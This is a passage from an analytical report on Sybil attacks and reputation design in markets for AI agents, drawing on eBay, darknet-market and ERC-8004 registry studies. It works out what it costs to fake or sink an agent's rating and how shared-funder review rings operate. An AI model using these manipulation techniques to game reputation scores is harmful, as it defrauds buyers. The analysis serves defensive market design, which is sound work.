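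In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with any established player they meet, even though that player sometimes cheats them. A newcomer becomes established after one round of good behavior. Two newcomers cooperate with each other, as do two established players. A player who breaks these rules does best to take a new name and pay the dues again.

Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round. If the group is very large and mistakes are very rare, established players need to cheat newcomers 58% of the time to make cheating each other unprofitable. A newcomer then gets an average of −0.05 in its first round, while an established player gets 1.06 per round. An established player who cheats another one gains 1, but if it is still in the game next round, it starts again as a newcomer and gets 1.11 less. It has a 90% chance of staying, so its expected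 loss is 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1, which cancels out the gain.

Dues are wasteful because an established player who cheats a newcomer gains 1 while the newcomer loses 2. The waste grows when players come and go quickly.

| Average stay | How often established players must cheat newcomers | Share of the gains from cooperation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 51% | 0.5% |
| 10 rounds | 58% | 5% |
| 4 rounds | 76% | 14% |

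One round of dues can't deter cheating if players stay for less than about 2.6 rounds on average, because too many cheats leave before they face the dues. This is true even if established players cheat every newcomer.

Newcomers face similar dues in real markets. Friedman and Resnick mention that an eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's check to clear but ship to an established buyer at once. In online trades of cards for the game Magic, the trader without a record had to send first. In Shapiro's model, the dues are the loss a newcomer takes on its first sale of a high-quality product.

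### Why no other rule does much better

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium gives players significantly more on average than paying dues does. Dues seem unfair to true newcomers, who have done nothing wrong, and a rule could waive them whenever nobody cheated in the previous round. But in a group of 1,000 players who each make mistakes 1% of the time, that happens only about once in 23,000 rounds.

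The proof starts from the fact that established players must do enough better than newcomers that nobody wants to cheat and return under a new name. In a small group, one player's cheating could change how everyone treats the next newcomers, and that alone would deter it. In a large group where many mistakes already happen, one more hardly changes anything, so the gap between established players and newcomers has to deter cheating. Friedman and Resnick then show that the least wasteful way to create this gap is for established players to take from newcomers. If newcomers merely did less business at first, they would lose out without anyone else gaining.

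The theorem applies when players can judge each other only by their histories. Escrow and tests of the work reduce what a cheat can gain, so a market that uses them can set lower dues. A market can also stop issuing free names.

### Fees, deposits and other charges

With an entry fee, newcomers pay their dues in money. If the market shares the fees equally among its members, nothing is wasted. But members have a reason to stay just to collect their share, and a newcomer who wants to make only one purchase will leave before getting its money back.

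If the market keeps the fees, the right fee is hard to set. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. With an average stay of ten rounds, nobody can expect to gain more than about 10 from the game. Deterring a rich player, who gains 1 by cheating, takes a fee of about 111. Poor players would stay out rather than pay 111 for something worth about 10 to them. A fee of 10 would let them in, but a rich cheat would lose the equivalent of only 0.1.

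Markets have other ways to make newcomers pay. Suppose the operator of a translation market wants a cheat who returns under a new name to lose about $50. The table uses the earlier 3% a month for the cost of capital and assumes an established translator makes $12 a day.

| Requirement | Cost to an honest newcomer | Cost to a returning cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee of $50 | $50, once | $50 |
| Refundable deposit of $50 | $1.50 a month | $50, if somebody establishes the misconduct |
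| Ten days of probation, with one $1 job a day | $114 in lost profit | Very little, if it prepared the new name in advance |
| Computing puzzle that costs $50 on an ordinary computer | $50 | Perhaps $5 on specialised hardware |
| Sponsor who loses $50 if the newcomer cheats | Whatever the sponsor charges | $50, if it has to compensate the sponsor |

The deposit costs an honest seller less than the fee unless the seller stays for more than about 33 months. But somebody has to decide when a seller has forfeited the deposit, and if only half of cheats lose theirs, it has to be $100 to have the same effect. The fee requires no judge, because the owner of a bad name has to buy another once customers start avoiding it. Friedman and Resnick consider this the fee's advantage on an internet where people distrust central authorities.

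Sponsorship works only if the sponsor has something to lose. If vouching is free, a cheat with one established name can vouch for any number of new ones. If the sponsor must pay $50 for each failure, a cheat that vouches for its own new names has to pay too.

### Why computing puzzles can't count people

Computing puzzles appeal to designers because nobody has to collect money or check documents. The market sends the newcomer a random number. The newcomer has to find other numbers that produce a result ending in a long run of zeros when a standard function scrambles them together with the market's number. It can only do this by trial and error, and each extra zero doubles the work, but the market can check the answer in one step.

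Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) shows that a puzzle can't prove that two names belong to two different parties, except under unrealistic conditions. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest computer to solve. If that computer needs a minute, a party with a thousand times the computing power can get a thousand names in that minute. The market also has to test everyone at once, because if it tests newcomers as they arrive, even the weakest computer can get 1,440 names a day by solving one puzzle after another.

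Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't stop one party from acquiring many names. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for it, a party that gets three names by any means can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of new ones. And if different members test newcomers at different times, one party can pass each test under a different name.

A system without a central authority can rule out these attacks only if all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone else at the same time, and each identity needs more parties to vouch for it than there are dishonest parties in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions impossible to meet in a large network.

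Some systems that appear to have no central authority have a hidden one. Douceur's examples include a storage network that identifies computers by their internet addresses, and so relies on the organisation that hands out addresses. Another example relies on keys built into hardware, which makes the manufacturer the authority. The same is true of the networks in Qazi's model, where each piece of hardware can have only one identity.

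Puzzles can still make names costly. If each name requires a puzzle that costs $5 to solve, a thousand names cost $5,000. But solving the puzzle wastes the $5, whereas an entry fee passes the money to someone who can use it. Puzzles also cost the least for whoever has the best hardware.

Deposits avoid one of these problems, because $50 locked up behind one name can't support another, whereas computing power can be reused as soon as a puzzle is finished. Disk space is tied up in the same way in a test Douceur describes, where each name has to store a large amount of unique data and produce random excerpts whenever asked. A party with $50,000 can still run 1,000 names without the market knowing that they belong together, but holding them costs $1,500 a month.

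### What darknet markets charge

Darknet markets have charged for seller accounts from the beginning. Silk Road at first auctioned a limited number of them and later switched to a fixed fee, according to Wikipedia's *Silk Road (marketplace)*. Auctioning accounts is risky because the highest bidder may plan to steal. Agora, which became the largest darknet market in 2015, charged about $500 for a seller account, according to *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017). A seller who took $50 from each victim would have to cheat ten buyers to pay for the next account. Markets may still require a payment from sellers, often called a "vendor bond", according to the security company Searchlight Cyber.

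*A qualitative mapping of Darkweb marketplaces* (2021), a survey of 41 markets, found that most were free to enter but some charged for access, including one called KickAss that charged $450. Newcomers to such markets could avoid the fee if a trusted member vouched for them. But people often resold these invitations on other markets, sometimes for a fraction of the fee, so a new name could cost much less than the market charged.

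The survey also describes a long probation on World Market, which let sellers collect payment before delivery only after they had 250 sales, $25,000 in revenue and 90% positive feedback. These requirements are hard to meet with real sales, but a seller could also buy from itself, and its main cost would then be the market's commission. If the commission were 5%, faking $25,000 of sales would cost $1,250 in commission.

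Established sellers could often skip part of this by using a cryptographic key to prove that they were the same seller as on another market. Most markets that accepted sales records from elsewhere even counted sales on sites the police had since closed. This helps honest sellers move between markets. It also makes abandoning a good name a bigger loss, because the owner loses customers on several markets at once.

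It is hard to tell how much fraud the fees prevented, because the markets that charged them also used escrow and ratings. The fees didn't prevent all of it, since the survey describes fraud by sellers as quite common when buyers ignore reputation. They also did nothing to stop market operators from stealing.

### What changes when newcomers are programs

An operator can spread the price of a name over many thefts. If it pays $50 for a name and a thousand copies of its agent steal $20 each, the fee comes to 5 cents per theft. The market can limit how much of its customers' money a new name may hold, because raising the fee to match the $20,000 stolen would exclude almost every honest developer. If a newcomer who pays a $50 fee can hold no more than $50 at a time, a cheat who takes everything only gets its fee back.

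The limit has to apply to the name as a whole, so a market needs to keep a single running total for each name. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, raises the concern that hundreds of running copies can present the same credential. Each copy passes every cryptographic check, so a market that checked them one at a time could allow each of them $50.

Fees can be very expensive for honest operators of short-lived agents. Suppose a developer takes 100 jobs a month and starts a new agent, with its own key, for each one. A $50 fee per key would cost $5,000 a month. Refundable deposits are much cheaper, but the market has to hold each one until customers have had time to complain. Locking up $50 for three days costs about 15 cents, which is still almost half of an average x402 payment. Giving new names worse terms until they build a reputation would be worse for this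 developer, because every job would be an agent's first.

Delays also deter people more than they deter programs. Suppose a market makes each new name wait 30 days before it can sell. A human fraudster with one account loses a month of income. An operator who registers a name every day will, after the first month, have a new one ready every day. Even if each name needs a $50 deposit during the wait, the delay adds only $1.50 to its cost. Probation has the same weakness, since an agent can profitably do small honest jobs under a hundred names at once.

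Operators already register agents in bulk. On Ethereum, Xiong and colleagues found that 446 transactions had created 15,607 agents, almost half of the total, with up to 182 in a single transaction. The top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents, though this doesn't prove that their owners were preparing a fraud. On the blockchain Base, an account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 new identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. Nobody can tell from the registry alone how many independent parties are behind the agents.

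### Binding agents to a principal

The developer with 100 short-lived agents could avoid paying 100 times if the market charged the principal rather than each agent. The principal would buy one long-lasting name and use its key to sign a permission for each agent. Customers would check the principal's record, and an agent that cheated would damage that record.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) defines such a permission formally. An agent has authority to do something only if the user who owns it has delegated that particular power to it, the current time is within the delegation period, and the user has not revoked the delegation. For example, a translation agent might receive permission to accept one job within the next ten minutes. A thief who stole the agent's key would then have only those ten minutes to misuse it, and the user's own key could be kept somewhere safer.

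The principal can use a pseudonym instead of its legal name if a large deposit backs the pseudonym. But the binding is weak if the principal's name is cheap to replace. A legal name doesn't help much if the principal is a company that someone can register for $100 and abandon, because returning under a new name then costs about $100.

Binding also shows how few parties may be behind many agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), cites Moltbook, a social network for agents. It had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals, or one for every 88 agents. One person may have good reasons to run 88 agents, but those agents shouldn't count as 88 independent opinions. Xiong and colleagues similarly recommend that ERC-8004 limit influence per principal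 instead of per address.

### One name per person

Friedman and Resnick's other alternative to dues is a certificate for an anonymous name, which each person can get only once in each market. An intermediary checks the applicant's identity and issues the certificate, and players cheat anyone who doesn't have one. An honest newcomer with a certificate pays no dues and needs no wealth, because everyone knows it can't start again under a new name. In the model, this restores full cooperation apart from mistakes.

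The intermediary doesn't need to know which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick compare the process to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside:

1. The applicant writes a new name on a sheet of paper and seals it in the envelope with the carbon paper.
2. The intermediary checks the applicant's identity and makes sure that this person hasn't applied before.
3. The intermediary signs the outside of the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet.
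4. The applicant opens the envelope and has a signed name that the intermediary has never seen.

In the electronic version, called a blind signature, the applicant disguises the new key by multiplying it by a random number, then removes that number after the intermediary has signed. The applicant should also wait a random time before using the name. Otherwise, the intermediary could guess that a name that appears on Tuesday afternoon belongs to someone who applied that morning.

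Interest in such schemes revived as AI made it easier to impersonate people online. A 2024 paper, cited in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), proposed "personhood credentials" as a way for users to show that they are real people without revealing who they are. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that proofs of personhood rely on a person's body or social ties, so they don't work for agents that anyone can copy.

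*Toward Web 4.0* suggests model fingerprints, statements from operators or deposits as possible substitutes. Fingerprints seem the least promising, because independent developers who use the same model would all share one, and a single developer could produce many by slightly changing the weights.

Reid and colleagues propose combining personhood with principal binding by giving each human principal at most one root credential and visibly binding every agent to its principal. This would make Sybil attacks much harder, but if the binding is visible everywhere, a competitor can again piece together an importer's suppliers and spending. Using a separate name in each market, as in Friedman and Resnick's scheme, would reveal less.

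A strict limit of one name could also shut someone out of a market for life because their agent fell for a prompt injection attack. A market could allow each person three unlinkable names, but a cheat could then abandon two and keep trading under the third. If each name could hold up to $700 of customers' money, as in the freight example, one person could steal $2,100 before running out of names.

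### Issuers, lost keys and rented credentials

Somebody has to issue the credentials. Reid and colleagues consider the technical standards mature but say no widely trusted issuer exists for agents. They compare the gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by automatically issuing free security certificates. Let's Encrypt had an easier job, because a program can check whether someone controls a website. Checking that a person hasn't applied before usually depends on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards, which some honest people don't have.

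The issuer would also have a lot of power. Friedman and Resnick expect a monopoly in each market, since competing issuers would have to share their lists of applicants to stop anyone from applying twice. They suggest auctioning the position and auditing the winner. Without audits, a dishonest issuer could invent any number of people and sell their credentials to cheats.

Lost and stolen keys are harder to deal with. Reid and colleagues note that without a central provider, nobody can reliably tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Credentials that expire quickly reduce the problem but are awkward for agents that run for months. Blind signatures make the problem worse, because the issuer doesn't know which name to cancel. If the issuer replaces every credential reported lost, cheats will report false losses to get extra names, but if it never replaces any, honest people who lose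 a key are shut out.

People may also rent out their credentials. Friedman and Resnick thought that most people would be very reluctant to let someone else use their true identity. But a person who never trades in a market loses little by selling the one name they could have had there. If enough people would do this for $20, a cheat can re-enter for $20 plus the trouble of finding a seller, however carefully the issuer checks documents.

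A credential that covered many markets would be more expensive to rent, because its owner could lose access to all of them. It would also link more of the owner's activities. Friedman and Resnick give the example of someone who sells both sex toys and children's toys and would rather not use the same name for both.

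## Feedback from past partners, and fake reviewers

A seller that paid $50 for its name has something to lose by cheating, but only if later customers find out, usually from earlier ones. On eBay and the darknet markets, this feedback works well enough that a good record is worth money. In the ERC-8004 registries, most feedback so far seems to come from groups of linked accounts.

### What a good record earned on eBay

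Sellers with good ratings may get better prices because of the ratings, or because they also write better listings and answer questions faster. To separate the two, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, had their co-author John Swanson, an established dealer in old postcards, sell under several names. His existing account had a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts, prepared 200 matched pairs of postcard lots, and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under the established name. He gave all buyers the same service and made the accounts' listings look different, and no buyer showed any sign of noticing that one person ran them all.

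After dropping two pairs because of a pricing mistake, Resnick and colleagues found that the established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names sold 56%. They estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established name. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 19%. Some of the difference may come from the dealer's old customers, who bid more often on the established name's lots.

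On a $15 lot, 8.1% is about $1.20. A seller who kept one buyer's $15 and reopened under a new name would lose that $15 in lower prices over about 12 sales. If the seller cheated 20 buyers before the first complaint appeared, it would take about 250 sales to lose the $300 gained. The new accounts' first positive ratings, up to 17 per account, made no detectable difference to what buyers would pay.

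In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues bought lots from three of their own new accounts and left one or two negative ratings on each. They then offered 35 more matched pairs for sale. The accounts with only positive ratings sold 16 lots and the accounts with negative ones sold 14, a difference that could easily be chance. The prices buyers would pay did not clearly differ either.

Buyers had good reason to care about those ratings. In earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no complaints got a neutral or negative rating in 0.71% of their next sales, compared with 2.5% for similar sellers with exactly one earlier complaint. But Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers never clicked through to the details, because the listing showed only the number of positive ratings minus negative ones.

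Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found a much larger effect when they followed eBay sellers over time. A seller's sales grew 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank 8% a week after it. If those rates lasted ten weeks, a seller who started with 100 sales a week would end up with 43 instead of 163. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage.

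This was an observational study, so the rating may not have caused the whole decline. A seller's neglect of the business could have led to both the first complaint and the lost sales. Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before they left eBay. Some of these sellers may have been cheating customers, but others may have disappointed them because their businesses were failing.

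How eBay displayed ratings may explain part of the difference between the two studies. In 2003 eBay began showing the percentage of positive ratings next to the net score. Resnick and colleagues cite an earlier version of Cabral and Hortacsu's work, in which the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after this change. A buying agent can read a seller's whole record in a moment, so the display should matter less to it. But the models in *CoopEval* did no better when they saw more of the history, so reading the whole record may not be enough.

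### Darknet sellers who had to start again

Reputation also benefits sellers where buyers can't go to court. *Order without Law* (Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten, 2017) studied a darknet drug market and found that sellers with better ratings charged more and sold faster than sellers with bad ratings or none.

Other studies have found mixed effects on prices. *The Risk Creates the Reward* (Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which a good reputation raised prices overall, but about 41% of the studies found no effect or a negative one. The effect may depend on the product. In the paper's own data on 10,465 drug deals on the market Silk Road 3.1, ratings affected the prices of non-prescription drugs more than those of prescription drugs. Buyers can often recognise a branded pill in a photograph, so they depend less on the seller's record. Agents that sell work a buyer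 can easily check should likewise gain less from good reviews.

The exit scam at Evolution in March 2015 let researchers measure what a seller loses by starting again. Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, put the theft at about $34 million, nearly three times the $12 million estimate given earlier. Sellers who moved to Agora, the only large market left, had to open new accounts with no ratings. Eschenbaum and Liebert recognised them by their encryption keys, which sellers publish so that buyers can send a delivery address safely. They compared each seller's prices for the same drug in the same quantity before and after the move.

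The sellers' prices fell gradually, by up to 9% on average after seven to nine weeks. The difference disappeared after 12 to 13 weeks, about as long as a new seller on Agora needs to build up a high rating. Eschenbaum and Liebert calculate that the move cost the average seller $4,800 in revenue.

Small differences in ratings mattered a lot. Before the scam, the most common rating among sellers who later moved was 99.5 or above. In the following month it was between 93 and 93.5, which was in the bottom 15% of sellers. Eschenbaum and Liebert estimate that a 1% lower rating reduces prices by about 1%, so a fall from 99.5 to 93 would reduce them by about 6.5%.

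The $4,800 roughly estimates what a well-rated darknet seller loses by abandoning its record. A seller holding more than that in prepaid orders could profit by keeping the money and starting again. But only about a tenth of Evolution's sellers moved to Agora, and they tended to be the better ones. They also had an innocent reason for their empty records and could show old customers the same key. A cheat has to hide its past, so it would probably lose more than they did.

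Buyers check these keys too. According to *Online Black-Markets*, after the police closed Silk Road in 2013, buyers used encrypted signatures to make sure that they were dealing with the same vendors on other sites. *Reputation transferability across contexts* (2020) followed more than 7,500 seller accounts on three darknet markets over three years, using 2.5 million feedback messages. Sellers who kept their identity when they moved to a new market had an advantage over newcomers. Comparing this with the results from Evolution suggests that an old record helps in a new market, but less than in the market where the seller earned it.

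The sellers who chose to keep their identity were mostly successful ones. Sellers with bad records can abandon their keys, so the records that move between markets are nearly all good. Buyers therefore have some reason to suspect a seller who arrives without a record after a market closes.

### Why nearly all ratings are good

*Traveling the Silk Road* (2012), a study of the original Silk Road, collected 187,825 ratings. Techdirt's *Silk Road* (2012) reported that 97.8% of them were 4 or 5 out of 5, and 1.4% were 1 or 2. Resnick and colleagues reported that 1% of ratings for sellers on eBay were negative. Most sales probably went well, but buyers also have reasons not to report the ones that didn't.

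One reason buyers withhold feedback is fear of retaliation. When Resnick and colleagues ran their experiment, eBay buyers and sellers rated each other, so a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return. Darknet buyers give sellers a home address, and Eschenbaum and Liebert suspect that this inflates ratings even more. Reviews also take effort and mainly help other people. About half of eBay's buyers left feedback anyway, which Resnick and colleagues attributed to courtesy.

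A buying agent can avoid retaliation by complaining under a fresh key, but a seller can also use fresh keys to praise itself. Agents may also be less likely than people to leave reviews out of courtesy, unless their owners program them to, and reviews on a blockchain cost money. Xiong and colleagues found that recording one review on Base typically cost 0.27 cents, about a quarter of the median x402 payment. That gives an honest customer little reason to leave a review, but it is cheap advertising for a seller that wants to fake its record.

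People also bought reputations on eBay. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2004) argued that sellers could gain from building up good feedback as buyers before they sold anything. eBay combined a user's ratings as a buyer and as a seller, so someone could make a series of cheap purchases, pay promptly and then start selling with a good score.

### How much of the ERC-8004 feedback is real

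Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and piece of feedback in the ERC-8004 registries on three blockchains, from their launch to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
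| Pieces of feedback | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |

Most of the 173,473 registrations were empty or followed a template. More than half of those on Ethereum had no link to a description. One trading-agent template supplied the description of 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues classed only 0.9% of agents as genuine, based on both the quality of each registration and signs that the owner had looked after it since.

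They then asked whether an agent's average rating could tell a stranger whether to trust it. For this, they argue, four conditions must hold:

1. The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. A minority of dishonest reviewers can't move the score as they like.
3. Each rating comes from a real dealing between the reviewer and the agent.
4. Manipulating the score costs more than the cheat can gain from it.

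They found that the average rating met none of them. ERC-8004's designers never recommended averaging everyone's feedback, though. They warn in the standard that this invites Sybil attacks, and they expect customers or outside services to decide which reviewers to count. But Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-rating systems the designers hoped for did not exist yet.

The first condition fails because reviewers can attach any label and almost any number to a rating. On Ethereum, some reviewers using the label "review" rated agents from 0 to 5, and others from 0 to 100. An agent that always received 4 out of 5 would therefore average 4, while a mediocre one rated out of 100 might average 60. On Base, 730 entries recorded revenue, with values up to about 5,000.

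Xiong and colleagues also found that, among 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on one blockchain were unrelated to scores on the other. Darknet sellers could carry at least part of their reputation to another market, but these agents' scores seem to contain little real information that could be carried over. Xiong and colleagues advise against combining records across blockchains until each one's feedback is reliable, because fake reviews would otherwise spread from the blockchain where they are cheapest.

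The third condition fails because anyone except an agent's registered owner or operator can rate it without having dealt with it. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain included neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Some of those reviewers might have been real customers who didn't attach evidence, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses, and found that only 6.2% had. The check counted a payment to anyone, so it could include reviewers who had never paid the agent they rated. It could also miss customers who paid from another account or used a free service.

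### How one review can move an average

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and someone wants to move the average to a target *t* with one more rating, *x*. The new average is the old total plus *x*, divided by *n* + 1. Setting this equal to *t* gives the formula in the study:

*x* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

The most-reviewed agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A rival could bring that average down to 0 with a single rating of about −155,000, and the registry accepts values down to −10^38. Having over a thousand honest reviews therefore doesn't protect an agent's average from one malicious reviewer.

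Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this attack, but not a slower one. To lift the average to *t* with ratings of 100, a cheat needs at least

*n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

of them. A translation agent with nine ratings averaging 70 would need 9 × 20 / 10 = 18 fake ratings to reach 90. One with 1,000 ratings averaging 85 would need 500, which would cost about $1.35 on Base. Pulling the agent with 1,552 ratings below 90 would take 171 ratings of zero, or about 46 cents.

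Most agents have far fewer ratings than that. Even with ratings limited to 100, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one more top rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. That one rating cost a median of $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum.

Whether this violates the fourth condition depends on what a cheat could gain. Among agents on Base to which Xiong and colleagues could attribute payments, the median had received 70 cents in total. That is 259 times the cost of the fake rating, but still not worth much effort to steal. If agents with high scores begin to attract $20,000 jobs, fake ratings will be worth far more, and nothing in the present design would make them cost more.

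### Reviewers with the same funder

A new blockchain account normally needs some cryptocurrency for fees before it can do anything. Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing who first sent money to each reviewer's account. If account A first funded B, and B first funded C, they put B and C in the same group. They also linked accounts across blockchains. They ignored first payments from programs rather than ordinary accounts, because such programs often belong to shared infrastructure.

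| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Some groups of reviewers behaved much like one person using many names. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 pieces of feedback, about three quarters of the blockchain's total, and gave a score of 70 in 73% of them. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a program. Each account gave a score of 100 to ten agents, one after another, and 79 of the accounts never did anything again. The basic test could miss a group like this because the money came through a program.

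Removing the flagged feedback mostly left agents with no score. Where some feedback remained, the effect on scores varied by chain. On Ethereum, flagged reviews had raised the median agent's score by 11 points, and by 15.9 points among agents that had a valid file and listed a service. On BNB Smart Chain, they had lowered the median score by 9.1 points, and on Base they made almost no difference. Deliberate promotion is a plausible explanation for the Ethereum result, because customers are most likely to choose agents with a valid file and a listed service. Sellers promoting their own agents are unlikely to have produced the results on the other two chains. Automated rating services might have produced them, and many labels on Base refer to risk assessments.

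### Could the test flag innocent reviewers?

Two customers who have never met can easily share a first funder. A cryptocurrency exchange often pays withdrawals from an ordinary account, so the test could link everyone who withdrew from the same exchange unless it excludes those accounts. An employer or a wallet company might also give each new user a few cents for fees.

Agent platforms are a likely source of such links. The account linked to Nookplot passed thousands of identities on to different addresses, which shows that one platform can set up agents for many users. If a platform also sent each user some starting money, the test would treat those users as one group, even if they reviewed agents independently.

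On Base, the test flagged 92.6% of the 770 reviews with proof of payment, the same share as for reviews without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a claimed payment is no sign of an honest review, because nobody checks it. But 669 of the 770 reviews referred to payments that they could find on the blockchain, all but one of which went to the escrow account of a single system, the Agent Commerce Protocol. At least 600 flagged reviews therefore refer to real payments. The reviewers may have been genuine customers who got their first money from the same place, or one party may have paid its own agents through the escrow. The test can't distinguish these cases, because the reviewers would share a first funder in both.

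The flagged percentages are therefore better read as the share of reviewers who may not be independent than as the share who are fake. A buyer still has good reason to give these reviewers' feedback less weight. The importer's agent shouldn't count 20 reviews from one company's employees as 20 separate opinions, even if every employee is honest.

Excluding exchanges and platforms would protect innocent reviewers, but cheats could then avoid the test by funding each fake reviewer with a separate withdrawal from an exchange. If each withdrawal cost 50 cents, 100 reviewers would cost $50 instead of the 27 cents that their reviews cost on Base. That might deter a cheat who wanted to sell a few one-cent services, but not one preparing to steal $20,000.

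### Repairs, and what they leave open

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to ERC-8004. The simplest are a standard test of whether an agent is live and a list of permitted labels, each with a fixed scale. These would make scores comparable but would not stop fake reviewers, who can use the same scales.

Another recommendation is to replace the average with a median, or with an average that leaves out the most extreme ratings. One absurd rating then can't move the score far, but when ratings have limits, a median is not always harder to manipulate than an average. Suppose the translation agent's nine ratings are all 70. Eighteen fake ratings of 100 would raise the average to 90, but ten would be enough to raise the median to 100.

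A median can also hide fraud. If an agent cheats 40% of its customers and they rate it 0, while the other 60% rate it 100, its median rating is 100. Its average is 60, which is a much better warning. For a buyer who mainly fears losing money, the share of deals that went wrong is more useful than either, provided the reports are real.

Xiong and colleagues would also limit how much any one reviewer, or any group of reviewers with the same funder, can affect a score. The first limit is worth having, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. The second depends on the funding test, so it would discount the ratings of some honest users of a shared platform and miss cheats who fund their accounts separately. Xiong and colleagues would also extend the ban on rating one's own agent to every account with the same funder as the owner, which would have the same two problems.

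The most promising change is to require each rating to refer to a payment or a completed task. The registry would have to check that the reviewer paid that agent. Attacking a rival would then cost much more. A cheat would have to spend $3,420 to leave 171 ratings of zero on a $20 translation service, but only $1.71 to do the same to a service that charges one cent. And if a cheat could use escrow to reject good work and get a refund, the attack would again cost little more than fees. Ignoring reviews of refunded jobs would prevent this, but it would also remove honest complaints from buyers who were refunded after a seller failed to deliver.

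Payments do much less to stop a seller from praising itself, because the seller keeps the money. Suppose the owner of a translation agent sends $20 from a fake customer to the agent, moves it on to the next fake customer and repeats this 1,000 times. The owner would spend about $8 on the reviews and network fees, assuming the fees that Ling and colleagues counted. The agent would then have 1,000 paid reviews and $20,000 in apparent sales, and the owner would still have the $20. eBay already tied ratings to completed sales, but Resnick and colleagues still planted negative reviews by buying postcards from their own accounts.

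A commission makes faking a record more expensive, as it does on darknet markets. At 5%, the 1,000 sales would cost the owner $1,000. The market could then measure a seller's record by the commission it has paid rather than by its sales. This fails if the cheat also runs the market, since the commission goes back to the cheat. A commission also makes trade more expensive for everyone else, and open protocols such as x402 have no operator who could collect it.

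Xiong and colleagues' last main proposal is to make influence over a score cost more when more money depends on it. They suggest giving reviews more weight when the reviewer has made larger payments, or requiring reviewers to put up a stake that they lose if a dispute goes against them. Weighting by payment fails when an owner trades with itself, because it can send large payments in a circle almost as cheaply as small ones. Stakes could work against a seller with a thousand fake customers, since each would need its own. But somebody has to judge the disputes, and a dishonest seller could dispute every honest complaint. A buyer who has just lost $20 would also have to risk more money to warn others, for no reward.

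Even with these repairs, the importer's agent knows nothing about the reviewers except what they did on the blockchain. A seller can imitate any pattern of payments between strangers if it controls all of them. Faking reviews would be harder if the importer's agent counted only reviewers linked to the importer by a chain of past dealings, because the seller would then have to win the trust of someone it doesn't control.

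## Trust scores that extra identities cannot raise

The importer's agent would be safer with a trust score that a cheat can't raise by adding identities, even when nobody can tell which identities are fake.

### Copying the whole market

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that extra identities can raise any useful score that treats all identities alike. Such a score depends only on the pattern of who rated or paid whom, so renaming the identities would not change it. Average ratings and customer counts are examples.

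To see why, suppose a translation agent ranks below a rival called Best in a market of 100 agents. Its owner creates 99 fake names, one for each of the other agents, and makes them rate one another exactly as the real agents do. Each fake also copies any rating its real counterpart gave the translation agent. The market now has two identical halves that meet at the translation agent, so the fake Best must get the same score as the real one. If the real Best still beats the translation agent, the owner controls a name that ties with Best. Otherwise, the fake names have raised the translation agent itself to at least Best's rank.

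Copying a whole market takes many identities, but *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem. Even if each cheat could add only one identity, no score that treats everyone alike would be safe on every network.

A score can avoid the theorem's limit if its calculation starts from one participant's own dealings. The fake half of the market contains a fake importer, but the real importer's agent starts its calculation from itself. A chain of dealings connects it to the real Best, and it can reach the fake Best only through the translation agent, so the two halves no longer look the same. Under this method, different buyers may see different scores for the same seller.

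The score has to start from a personal viewpoint and also limit how much trust can pass through each link. Suppose the importer's agent instead counted the reviews of everyone it could reach through a chain of dealings. If one honest agent in the chain had ever dealt with a cheat, the cheat could link itself to 10,000 fake reviewers, and all their reviews would count.

### EigenTrust

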